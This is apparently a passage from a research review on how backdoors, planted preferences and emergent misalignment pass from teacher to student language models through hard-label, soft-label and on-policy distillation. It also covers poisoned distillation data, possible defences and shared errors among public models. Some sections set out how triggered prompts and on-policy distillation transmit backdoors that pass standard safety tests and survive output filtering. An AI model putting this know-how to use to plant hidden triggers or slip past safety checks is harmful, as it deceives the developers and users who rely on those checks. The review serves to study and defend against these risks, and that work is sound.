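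The students did not copy the teacher's behaviour exactly. The teachers refused with one fixed sentence, which none of the students ever reproduced, so a standard test that searches for this sentence gave every student a score of 0%. Mansurov and colleagues found the refusals only by having another language model judge the replies. Some students replied that the trigger word was a mistake in the question, so they may have learned to refuse prompts with odd words rather than to recognise one trigger. Mansurov and colleagues did not test other inserted words.

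### Why a conditional flaw is harder to pass on

Unlike a backdoor, a broad property such as a general preference needs no trigger, so it can slightly shift the teacher's probabilities at thousands of positions in ordinary text. A student trained on hard labels gets only one sampled word at each position, but over that many positions the random variation averages out and the shift remains.

A backdoor leaves fewer traces. Suppose that 300 of the distillation prompts contain a word related to the trigger, and that on each of them the backdoor raises the teacher's chance of refusing from zero to 0.2%. The chance that the teacher refuses none of the 300 is

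$$0.998^{300}\approx 0.55.$$

The hard-label data would contain no visible trace of the backdoor more than half the time. A soft-label student would receive the raised probability on all 300 prompts. If that probability were zero, as it nearly is when the trigger is rare and the data is clean, neither student could learn the backdoor from the data.

By this reasoning, enough hard labels should also transmit a backdoor. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that they can. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They distilled the teacher into a copy of its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, using only number sequences.

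Three students trained on soft labels for about 90,000 sequences answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never on prompts with men's names or no names. The soft labels covered only the tokens used in number sequences, so they included no probabilities for French words. The students must have learned the rule from small changes in how the teacher continued the numbers.

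With hard labels, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. One student first answered in French after training on about 3.4 million examples, then reached 17% and ended at 8.5%. The hard-label teacher was made differently, so the factor of 50 does not measure exactly how much information hard labels lose. Still, the result suggests that Mansurov and colleagues may have found that sampled text did not transmit the backdoor because they used only 3,000 examples.

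This kind of transfer is fragile. The rate ranged from 15% to 39% across the three soft-label students, and it never rose above 1% when Dubiński and colleagues trained LoRA corrections of the same size throughout the network instead of only in its attention layers. The teacher and students also shared a base model, which the theory section suggests matters when the data have no visible connection to the flaw.

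### When the distillation data contain the trigger

Distillation data often come from public sources, so an attacker who supplies the teacher might also slip triggered prompts into the data. Such prompts largely remove the advantage of hard labels. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2% of the prompts and compared four methods, using Llama 3.2 3B as both teacher and student. The backdoor was meant to produce harmful answers.

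| Method | Harmful answers with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 57% | 7% |
| Soft labels, forward KL divergence | 62% | 8% |
| Soft labels, reverse KL divergence | 53% | 17% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL divergence | 89% | 16% |

The difference between hard labels and ordinary soft labels is smaller than the variation between runs. Once the teacher answers triggered prompts, its text shows the behaviour, so the student can learn it without the teacher's probabilities. On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor more strongly than either kind of label. The direction of the KL divergence can't explain this, because reverse KL gave the lowest transfer rate when the student trained on the teacher's text.

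In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, so the answers need not contain anything harmful. Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer before the teacher scored the rest, and the backdoor still transferred. To find out how, they replaced the teacher's log-probabilities for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt with the average of the two. Across four teacher–student pairs, the gap between the students' behavior on triggered and clean prompts fell close to zero. This is good evidence that the difference between the teacher's two sets of log-probabilities transmits the backdoor.

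On-policy distillation can make a student look safer while giving it a backdoor. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that refused ordinary harmful requests but answered them when a trigger was present. After training with the trigger in 3% of the prompts, a Qwen 2.5 3B student answered about 67% of triggered harmful requests. Without the trigger it answered fewer than 5%, a lower rate than before distillation, so a standard safety test would have shown an improvement.

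Longer training also helped the backdoor transfer. With only ten triggered prompts added to 1,000 clean ones, the same student showed almost no sign of the backdoor after eight passes over the data, but answered 67% of triggered requests after sixteen. Backdoors were harder to pass to a smaller model. A 1.5B student of a 3B teacher still showed almost no sign of the backdoor after sixteen passes with ten triggered prompts, although it answered about 81% of triggered requests when 3% of the prompts were triggered.

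If the data contain the trigger, a student might learn the backdoor from the data and not need the teacher's probabilities. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with control students that had no teacher. These trained on the same 3,000 prompts with answers written by people, except that the answer to each of the 150 triggered prompts was the refusal that the backdoor was meant to produce. The researchers also tried six other strings of the same length, to see whether the models recognised the trigger or reacted to anything unusual. They define selectivity as

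$$S = A - \bar C,$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the real trigger and $\bar C$ is the average rate with the six false ones.

The next table gives the results for a trigger that always appeared in the same position.

| Student | Distilled with soft labels | No teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned almost as much from the 150 examples alone as from a backdoored teacher. The Qwen student needed the teacher, but mostly for the text of its answers. When Sumit and colleagues trained it on that text without the teacher's probabilities, its selectivity was 0.40. The teacher made more difference when the trigger's position varied, adding 0.44 to the Gemma student's selectivity and 0.16 to the Llama student's. The Qwen student did not learn to recognise the trigger in that setting.

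The students' backdoors could also differ from their teachers'. The Qwen teachers refused on 99% of the false strings as well as on the real trigger, so they had learned to react to almost any odd ending. Their students refused on 95% of real triggers but only 44% of false ones. The Gemma teachers often responded to the trigger in positions where it had never appeared in their training, while their students mostly responded only where it had appeared in their own training data. A tester who put the trigger elsewhere could wrongly conclude that a Gemma student had no backdoor.

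### Poisoned data and a clean teacher

Even a clean teacher can help to create a backdoor if someone has tampered with the distillation data. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation*, studied this with small image classifiers. Their students minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{label}}$ measures disagreement with the labels in the dataset and $\ell_{\text{teacher}}$ measures disagreement with the teacher's probabilities.

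In ordinary poisoning, an attacker adds pictures with a small mark and the wrong label to the training data. On CIFAR-100, the attack worked over 80% of the time when the student learned only from the labels ($\lambda=0$), but almost never when it learned only from the teacher ($\lambda=1$). The clean teacher still classified the marked pictures correctly, so its outputs corrected the false labels.

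That protection fails if the teacher gets the poisoned pictures wrong. Wu and colleagues added adversarial changes to the marked pictures, which made the teacher give the attacker's answer. The student learned to connect that answer with the mark, and so acquired a backdoor. On test pictures with no adversarial changes, the mark fooled the student more than 70% of the time at every value of $\lambda$. Wu and colleagues tested this only on small pictures, and the attacker needed to know enough about the teacher to fool it.

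### What helps a defender

Keeping triggers out of the distillation data is the best-supported defence against ordinary backdoors. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues found no transfer in any model family, even with soft labels. But a developer rarely knows the trigger and cannot remove every common word. Using data that an attacker could not predict may help. When De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words to suit Alpaca, the backdoor worked 24% of the time in a student distilled on Alpaca but 8–9% of the time in students distilled on two other collections. Switching to another popular dataset is not a reliable defence, however, because the 60% result came from a backdoor designed with several collections in mind.

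Hard labels also reduce the risk if the data contain no triggers. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests on ordinary instructions, students gained at least as much on the benchmarks from hard labels as from soft ones. People can also read hard-label answers to check for unexplained refusals or other strange behaviour. But hard labels offer little protection if triggered prompts get into the data and nobody removes the teacher's answers to them.

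A second language model from an independent source could check a suspect teacher's answers, much as Wu and colleagues' clean teacher corrected ordinary false labels. Two unrelated suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. None of these experiments tested such a check on language models. Using a student from a different family is not enough to block a backdoor, since the French backdoor transferred from Llama to Mistral.

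Developers can also test the finished student. Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing it with its teacher and with a student trained without a teacher. They also recommend trying a suspected trigger in several positions, alongside similar false triggers. Luo and colleagues tried a defence that does not require a suspected trigger. They limited how strongly any single token could change the student during on-policy distillation, which delayed the backdoor in some settings but did not reliably prevent it.

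Most of these students had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and each study used only a few triggers and behaviours. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their tests only once. The largest pair was Fu and colleagues' 32B Qwen teacher and 8B student, both much smaller than leading commercial models. It is also unclear how the results apply to larger datasets. Sumit and colleagues found that their Qwen student learned the backdoor from 150 triggered prompts out of 3,000 but not from 60, and they could not tell whether the number or the percentage mattered. If the number matters, a few hundred triggered prompts could be enough to plant a backdoor among millions of clean ones.

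## Experiments that plant a preference or misaligned behaviour in the teacher

In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher a preference, have it write about something unrelated, and test whether a student picks up the preference from that text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, did this with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model:

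1. They instructed the model to love owls and to think about them all the time. With this instruction, it served as the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 answers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those answers, without the instruction about owls.
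5. They asked this student for its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Answers shifted in the same direction for all ten animals and trees in the main test. Students of a teacher with no instruction showed no such shift. Numbers from teachers instructed to prefer other animals did not make students name the owl more often either, so training on numbers in general can't explain the result.

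Cloud and colleagues also looked for hidden references to the animals. A language model that tried to identify the teacher's preference from the numbers did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not transfer the preference. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, so their order mattered. The preferences also transferred through short Python programs after a filter had removed the few programs that seemed to refer to the animal.

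### A misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. They also trained two control teachers, one to write secure code and the other to write insecure code only for users who asked for it for educational purposes.

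Each teacher produced number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from them. The student of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and less than 1% for students of the control teachers. Some of the misaligned answers called for crime and violence.

Misalignment also passed through worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and no sign of misalignment, discarding 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. The test questions asked for answers in a format similar to the training data, which the researchers found made the effect larger, so these rates may overstate what a user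 would see.

### Matching starting weights by imitation

As the theory section explained, a student that shares its teacher's starting weights should move towards the teacher on any data. Cloud and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a design similar to the digit experiment in that section. The teacher learned to recognise digits through the usual ten outputs. The student was trained on random noise to copy only the teacher's 50 extra, meaningless outputs, but it still recognised digits with high accuracy.

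A student with different starting weights did not learn the digits in this way, but it learned some of them if the researchers first trained it to copy the extra outputs that the teacher had produced before learning any digits. In a version with only three extra outputs, more of this preparation raised the student's accuracy to at most about 37%. After the preparation, having the same design as the teacher made little difference. Imitation can therefore partly replace a shared start, so one round of distillation might make a model more likely to pick up traits in the next.

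Language models gave similar results. Among GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, preferences passed reliably from a model to a copy of itself. The only pair of different models that passed them to each other was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. According to an OpenAI developer, those two share an initialisation, while the mini and nano models do not. Preferences also mostly failed to pass between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 7B, even though the researchers tested only animal preferences that each model could pass to a copy of itself.

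These comparisons suggest that the starting weights matter, but they can't isolate the effect of the weights, because GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5 7B also differ in size, design and training data.

### Changing one link at a time

Tang and colleagues separated these links using the language model Pythia-160M. Its developers had also released versions meant to differ only in starting weights or only in the order of the training text. Tang and colleagues found from the released files that the versions meant to have different starting weights had switched to the original's weights after the first training step, so they trained two new models that did start from different weights.

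They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences about a favourite animal with one animal, such as "dog". The teacher then wrote number sequences, and a student trained on 10,000 of them. To test the student, they measured the probability it gave the teacher's animal as the next word in 50 new sentences. A control for each student trained the same way on numbers from a model without the planted preference.

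The researchers repeated this with thousands of combinations of teachers, students and training settings. The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and by how many percentage points those students exceeded their own matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | |
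| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same initialisation, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Different initialisation, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
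| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

None of these links is necessary for transfer. Even when two Pythia models differed in both initialisation and data order, 5,010 students beat every control. By one test's estimate, more than 586 would do so by chance only 5% of the time.

The links still make a large difference to how much transfers. In Pythia, using the same model as teacher and student had by far the strongest effect. A shared initialisation came next, and a shared data order added little on its own. When initialisation and data order both differed, the median gain was only 0.8 points, even leaving out the 81% of students that did not beat every control.

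The ranking is different for the OLMo models, which have about a billion parameters. Pairs that shared only their training text did better than pairs that shared only their initialisation, which did no better than pairs that shared neither. One possible reason is that training on different text moves two models further apart than training on the same text in a different order, which would weaken the effect of a shared initialisation. The two families also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't show whether that is the reason. Small differences between rows mean little, because the highest control score depends on how many controls there are and how much they vary.

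Two models trained with the same recipe can still differ enough to weaken transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original starting weights and data order, but on different hardware. Transfer between the retrained model and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initialisation and different data orders. Small numerical differences had presumably built up over 143,000 training steps, much as they did in Jagielski and colleagues' image classifiers.

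Cloud and colleagues' failures to find transfer between different models are compatible with these successes. They averaged a few runs per pair of models, which could easily miss a gain of one or two points, while Tang and colleagues searched thousands of runs for unusually high scores. The two groups also measured different things. Cloud and colleagues counted sampled answers, and an animal's probability can rise a lot before a model names it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, whereas distillation barely affected that ability in OLMo.

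### Soft labels and the direction of transfer

The advantage of using the same model largely disappeared with soft labels. For these tests, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents that treated, for example, people's love of bears as common knowledge, then trained students by on-policy distillation. Whether teacher and student shared initialisation, data order, both or neither, every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

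The researchers also tried 30 teacher-student pairs with different base models, including larger Pythia models and pairs from different families. The student picked up the preference for bears in 26 of them. In 13, it picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

This is probably because soft labels can reveal the preference directly. The researchers removed text that mentioned the animal, but the soft labels still showed that the teacher gave "bear" a higher probability. To test this, they trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, with and without 43 animal names. Removing the names sharply reduced transfer within the same model, though some remained. When Pythia-160M was the teacher for the larger Pythia-410M, almost none remained. Most of the transfer between these different models therefore seems to have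 come from the probabilities of animal names, while the transfer that didn't rely on those names depended more on using the same model.

Transfer could also be strong in one direction and weak in the other. Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. To investigate, the researchers used saved versions of the same model from different points in its pretraining. With hard labels, they found that a simple product described most of the results:

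$$T(A\to B)\approx s_A\,r_B.$$

Here $s_A$ is how well version $A$ passes on a preference and $r_B$ is how well version $B$ acquires one. These two quantities, with a correction for how close the two versions were in training, explained about 95–98% of the variation in Pythia.

In an invented example, $A$ has $s_A=0.8$ and $r_A=0.2$, while $B$ has $s_B=0.3$ and $r_B=0.9$. Transfer is 0.72 from $A$ to $B$ but 0.06 from $B$ to $A$. A similarity measure that gives each pair one score could not predict this difference. Transfer from $A$ to a copy of itself is 0.16, so a different model can be a better student than an identical one.

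The two abilities also develop at different times. With soft labels, teachers taken from step 2,000 of pretraining passed their preference to students from much later in training. Later teachers had a stronger preference, but passed almost none of it to students from step 2,000. A model may therefore fail a test of passing a trait to itself because it is a poor student, even if it could teach another model effectively.

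### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on details of the training method. Using 10,000 number sequences, they varied the rank of the LoRA correction, which sets how many independent directions it has. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at very low and high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. The rank that gave the strongest transfer varied by animal. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

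They also found that the student needed a similar context in training and testing to show the preference. When they trained and tested a Qwen student with its standard system prompt, which says that it is Qwen, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers. When they tested it without a system prompt, it did so in at most 13.1%, compared with 8.9% before training. Turning off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

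Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, replied that the rise and fall with rank came from using one learning rate throughout, when lower ranks needed higher rates. When Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference well. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 sequences but succeeded with more data, up to a million sequences for full fine-tuning. Forty passes over the same 10,000 sequences worked less well than two passes over 25,800 different ones.

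In a later and larger study, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested why low ranks work so well. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With a penalty on large weight changes, a rank-256 student acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student without the penalty. They suggest that a student with less freedom to change fits the numbers with a simpler solution, and that simpler solutions express the preference more strongly. If so, small corrections and weight penalties, which developers might use to keep a model close to its original behaviour, can strengthen this kind of transfer.

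Other studies also find the effect outside the middle ranks:

- In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students learned from 100,000 number sequences. The average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait fell only slightly between ranks 8 and 256, from 3.87 to 3.42.
- Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Pythia-160M on 10,000 sequences. The preference transferred with plain gradient descent but not with AdamW, a more common training algorithm, at any of eight learning rates.
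- In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents found that high-rank LoRA transferred a preference for cats better when it changed only the early layers. Further tests confirmed this for all five traits they tried.

The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, but Nief and colleagues were right that ordinary full fine-tuning on 10,000 number sequences usually fails to produce it. Their point about context has stronger support, as Cloud and colleagues also got more consistent results from Qwen when they put a few numbers before each test question. Results also depend on which question is asked. Feng and colleagues found that many students named "Qwen" as their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

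This dispute affects how to interpret cases where a preference does not pass between different models. The models may be too different, or the researchers may have used the wrong learning rate or too little data. For example, Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tuned their training settings in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* and got Llama 3.1 8B students to name the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time.

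### What carries the preference

A full explanation must cover how a preference for owls changes the teacher's numbers, which numbers carry the signal, and what the student learns from them. The main proposals address different parts, so more than one could be right.

Hadley and Gultepe propose that the teacher's numbers change because of chance connections in its weights. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might write 648 slightly more often. A student with the same weights has the same connection, so learning to write 648 also strengthens its preference for owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the effect if it came from meaningful associations.

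This result supports the idea that accidental connections can carry a preference, which would explain why transfer usually works best when the teacher and student are the same model. It is less clear that these connections carry most of the signal in a normal model, since the noise could also have made the models easier to change in general. If the explanation is right, giving the teacher and student different noise should remove the advantage.

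An earlier proposal attributes transfer to links between particular tokens, where raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises that of others. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur and colleagues, 2025) reports that telling Qwen2.5 7B to love a certain number can make the model more likely to choose a certain animal. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) later found that transfer did not require such links.

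Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. According to Nief and colleagues, leaving these tokens out of training eliminated the effect. This account fits Feng's finding that new sequences help more than repeated ones, because new sequences contain new divergence tokens, each of which rules out some preferences the teacher might have.

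In some models, however, much of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences had none of the original order and no connection to the prompt. They still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling greatly weakened transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the importance of order seems to vary between models.

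Blank and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction that has much the same effect as the teacher's instruction when added to a model's activations. Evidence for this is mixed. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the student's LoRA correction reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64. Hadley and Gultepe found a close match to the teacher's steering vector when they had created the preference by adding one, but not when they had used a written instruction. With the written instruction, they also failed to train a steering vector directly from the numbers. Students may therefore learn different things depending on how the teacher acquired its preference.

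Another proposal, from Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026), is log-linearity. If a model's log-probabilities respond to an instruction in a roughly linear way, many small shifts towards answers that the instruction favours should add up to the effect of the instruction itself. As Feng and colleagues describe the method, it uses existing pairs of answers in which people preferred one, $r^+$, to the other, $r^-$. For a prompt $p$ and an instruction $s$, each pair gets the score

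$$w=\left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)}\right]-\left[\log \frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ gives the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher finds the preferred answer four times as likely as the other when told to love owls, and twice as likely otherwise. The score is then $\log 4-\log 2$, or about 0.69. A student that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference, although the teacher wrote none of the text.

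This account requires only that the instruction favours similar answers in the teacher and student, which could happen between models from different families. The two models need not share accidental connections.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) suggests that meaning plays some part in transfer even within one model. The study measured how much a student's probability rose for each of 30 possible answers. In all 30 experimental settings, gains were larger among related answers than between unrelated groups. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other answer gained more than the teacher's in 75.3% of cases, but this is weaker evidence, because it would happen about 97% of the time if the 30 answers were ranked at random.

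The patterns between groups were also similar across five models from different families, with median correlations of 0.46–0.72, which would not be expected if the connections were purely accidental. Zhao and Zhong tested several predictors of which traits would gain from which teachers. In Qwen2.5, the two best predictors both used activations. One added the change that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations to the untrained student's activations, and its correlations with the pattern were 0.35–0.81. The other compared the direction of that change with a direction that promotes the answer (0.28–0.81). Similar changes in the teachers' output probabilities usually predicted the pattern less well (0.28–0.72), and measures based on linked tokens mostly predicted it poorly. All of these experiments used the same model as teacher and student, so they don't show that related traits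 would pass between model families.

### Misalignment through on-policy distillation

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment passes to a student that writes its own training text. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful answers to one narrow type of request, such as medical advice. Each student started from the same well-behaved model as its teacher and trained on harmless prompts, which were either mathematics problems or a broad mix of requests for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries.

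The table gives the average share of misaligned but coherent answers from Llama 3.1 8B students. The teachers' average was 83.3%, and the original model's was 6.7%.

| Method | Broad mix of requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Soft labels on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On the broad mix, on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than hard labels did, although the teacher supplied only its probabilities for words the student had written. Askin and colleagues also removed every misaligned answer the student wrote and trained it on the remaining 80–85%, but it became just as misaligned. Fu and colleagues found the same with backdoors, so filtering the student's text is not a reliable defence if the teacher is misaligned.

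Mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment than everyday requests did, even with more than six times as many examples. This may be because they leave less room for a misaligned answer. The teacher's answers to everyday requests may also have contained slightly bad advice that the filter missed, which could have inflated the results for hard labels and for soft labels on the teacher's text. Missed bad advice can't explain the on-policy result in the same way, because the teacher wrote none of the text used there.

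A further experiment separated the model that wrote the text from the model that scored it. The researchers used two misaligned versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. When the medical model did the scoring, the student was misaligned 52.8% of the time across four kinds of request if the medical model had also written the answers, and 51.7% if the sports model had written them for the same prompts. When the sports model did the scoring, the rates were 16.4% on its own answers and 12.8% on the medical model's. The student's behaviour therefore depended mainly on which model supplied the probabilities.

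The same methods, used with a well-behaved teacher on the broad mix of requests, also brought misaligned students back close to their original behaviour, without any data written specifically for safety training. The recovery was more complete than the misalignment had been, possibly because the original models had already gone through extensive safety training.

### Preferences that cross model families

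Askin and colleagues' students always shared a base model with their teachers. The clearest cases of a trait passing between model families through text involve preferences. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) transferred positive feelings about Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan through ordinary-looking text. The transfer was sometimes inexact, and training on pro-Stalin data could produce a student that preferred Lenin.

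A later paper from the same group, *Phantom Transfer* (2026), used answers to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. According to Feng and colleagues, the researchers removed answers that mentioned the teacher's favourite subject. They also used a language model to remove subtler signs, and told it which subject to look for. The preference still passed to students from other model families.

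Unlike lists of numbers, ordinary answers can carry a preference through their meaning. For example, an answer about holidays or food can lean towards Britain without naming it. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify by reading the data. Two other research groups attribute the transfer between model families to these traces, and Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. It would also explain why preferences transfer between families more easily through full text than through numbers, since models from different developers learn similar meanings but not the same accidental connections.

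Tang and colleagues note that Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method also works when the teacher and student come from different model families. The two models have even less contact in this method, because the teacher only scores existing text and the student trains on what the teacher selected. Checking which model wrote a dataset would not reveal this link, so a developer would also need to know which models had filtered or ranked the data.

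## Shared failures among models in public use

The researchers knew how the models in their experiments were linked because they had made the links. Outsiders depend on what developers disclose to learn how released models are linked.

Some developers disclose which models they used to train others. In early 2025, DeepSeek made its small R1 models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text from its much larger R1 model, so each combines one company's base model with another company's training text. Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, partly on-policy, and Google trained Gemma 3 with soft labels. Developers who train on a rival's outputs without permission have reason not to disclose it, so there may be more links than those known.

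### Fine-tuned classifiers and their parents

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, measured how common fine-tuning links are on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. They collected 45,688 text classifiers and searched the site's records for each one's parent, the model it was fine-tuned from. Where the records were blank, they had ChatGPT read the model's description. They found a parent for about 65% of the classifiers. Among those whose parent was also a text classifier, 31% came from ten parents. The most popular parent, with 137 known descendants, uses DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT.

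Qin and colleagues then attacked ten pairs of parent and descendant models with six methods, including misspelling words, swapping in synonyms and rephrasing sentences. For each pair, they counted how many of the attack samples that fooled the parent also fooled the descendant. The average was 78.57%, although the paper's introduction gives 71.3%. The only baseline was the descendants' average failure rate under the same attacks, 58.24%. They did not try the samples on unrelated models.

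The 20-point difference could therefore have nothing to do with descent. Suppose that attacks on half of all sentences fool any given model 95% of the time, and attacks on the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate is 57.5%. But an attack that fooled one model probably used a sentence from the first half, so it will fool a second, unrelated model 82% of the time. Katzir and Elovici found that success depended heavily on the original picture, and the same may well be true of sentences.

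The paper also does not make clear whether the same altered text was sent to both parent and descendant or each model was attacked separately, starting from the same original sentence. If each model was attacked separately, 78.57% would not be a transfer rate in the usual sense. The test texts were all English film and product reviews, but the ten pairs included classifiers for hate speech, suicidal messages and Japanese sentiment. A hate-speech detector does not classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, so some of the counted errors are hard to interpret.

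Weaknesses probably pass down these chains, since they often did in controlled tests on fine-tuned vision models. But this study doesn't show how often that happens in these chains.

### When two language models are both wrong

The largest studies of language models look at ordinary mistakes on multiple-choice tests, not at attacks, which cause a different kind of failure. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments, the image classifier that agreed most often with its target was one of the worst proxies for attacking it. Still, ordinary mistakes are easy to compare across hundreds of models.

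Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models) and Stanford's HELM (71 models). For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%.

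They then used regression to estimate how much different links add. The table gives the increase in percentage points, with the other measured factors held constant. The last row is the sum of their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Property of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | – |
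| Both more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Most of the agreement remains without these links. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy, from different developers and with different architectures, would give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both miss, which is 27 percentage points above random choice. On HELM, agreement between two average models from different developers is also 27 points above random choice.

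On Hugging Face, "architecture" is a software label such as Qwen2 or Llama, and many models labeled Qwen2 are other people's fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's models. The 7.6 points may therefore come from a shared pretrained base as much as from a shared design. The standard errors are too small because Kim and colleagues treated 60,726 pairs as independent observations, although the pairs come from only 349 models.

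Known links between models don't account for every pair that fails alike. One of Meta's vision-language models and a Llama text model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which makes sense because Meta built the first on a related text model. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of theirs, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Such close agreement is unlikely to be an accident, yet a regression would count the two as a pair from different developers.

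### Tempting answers and favourite letters

Random choice is a poor baseline for shared errors if one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models may have learned the same misconception from related data, but a plausible wrong option could also mislead models that have nothing in common.

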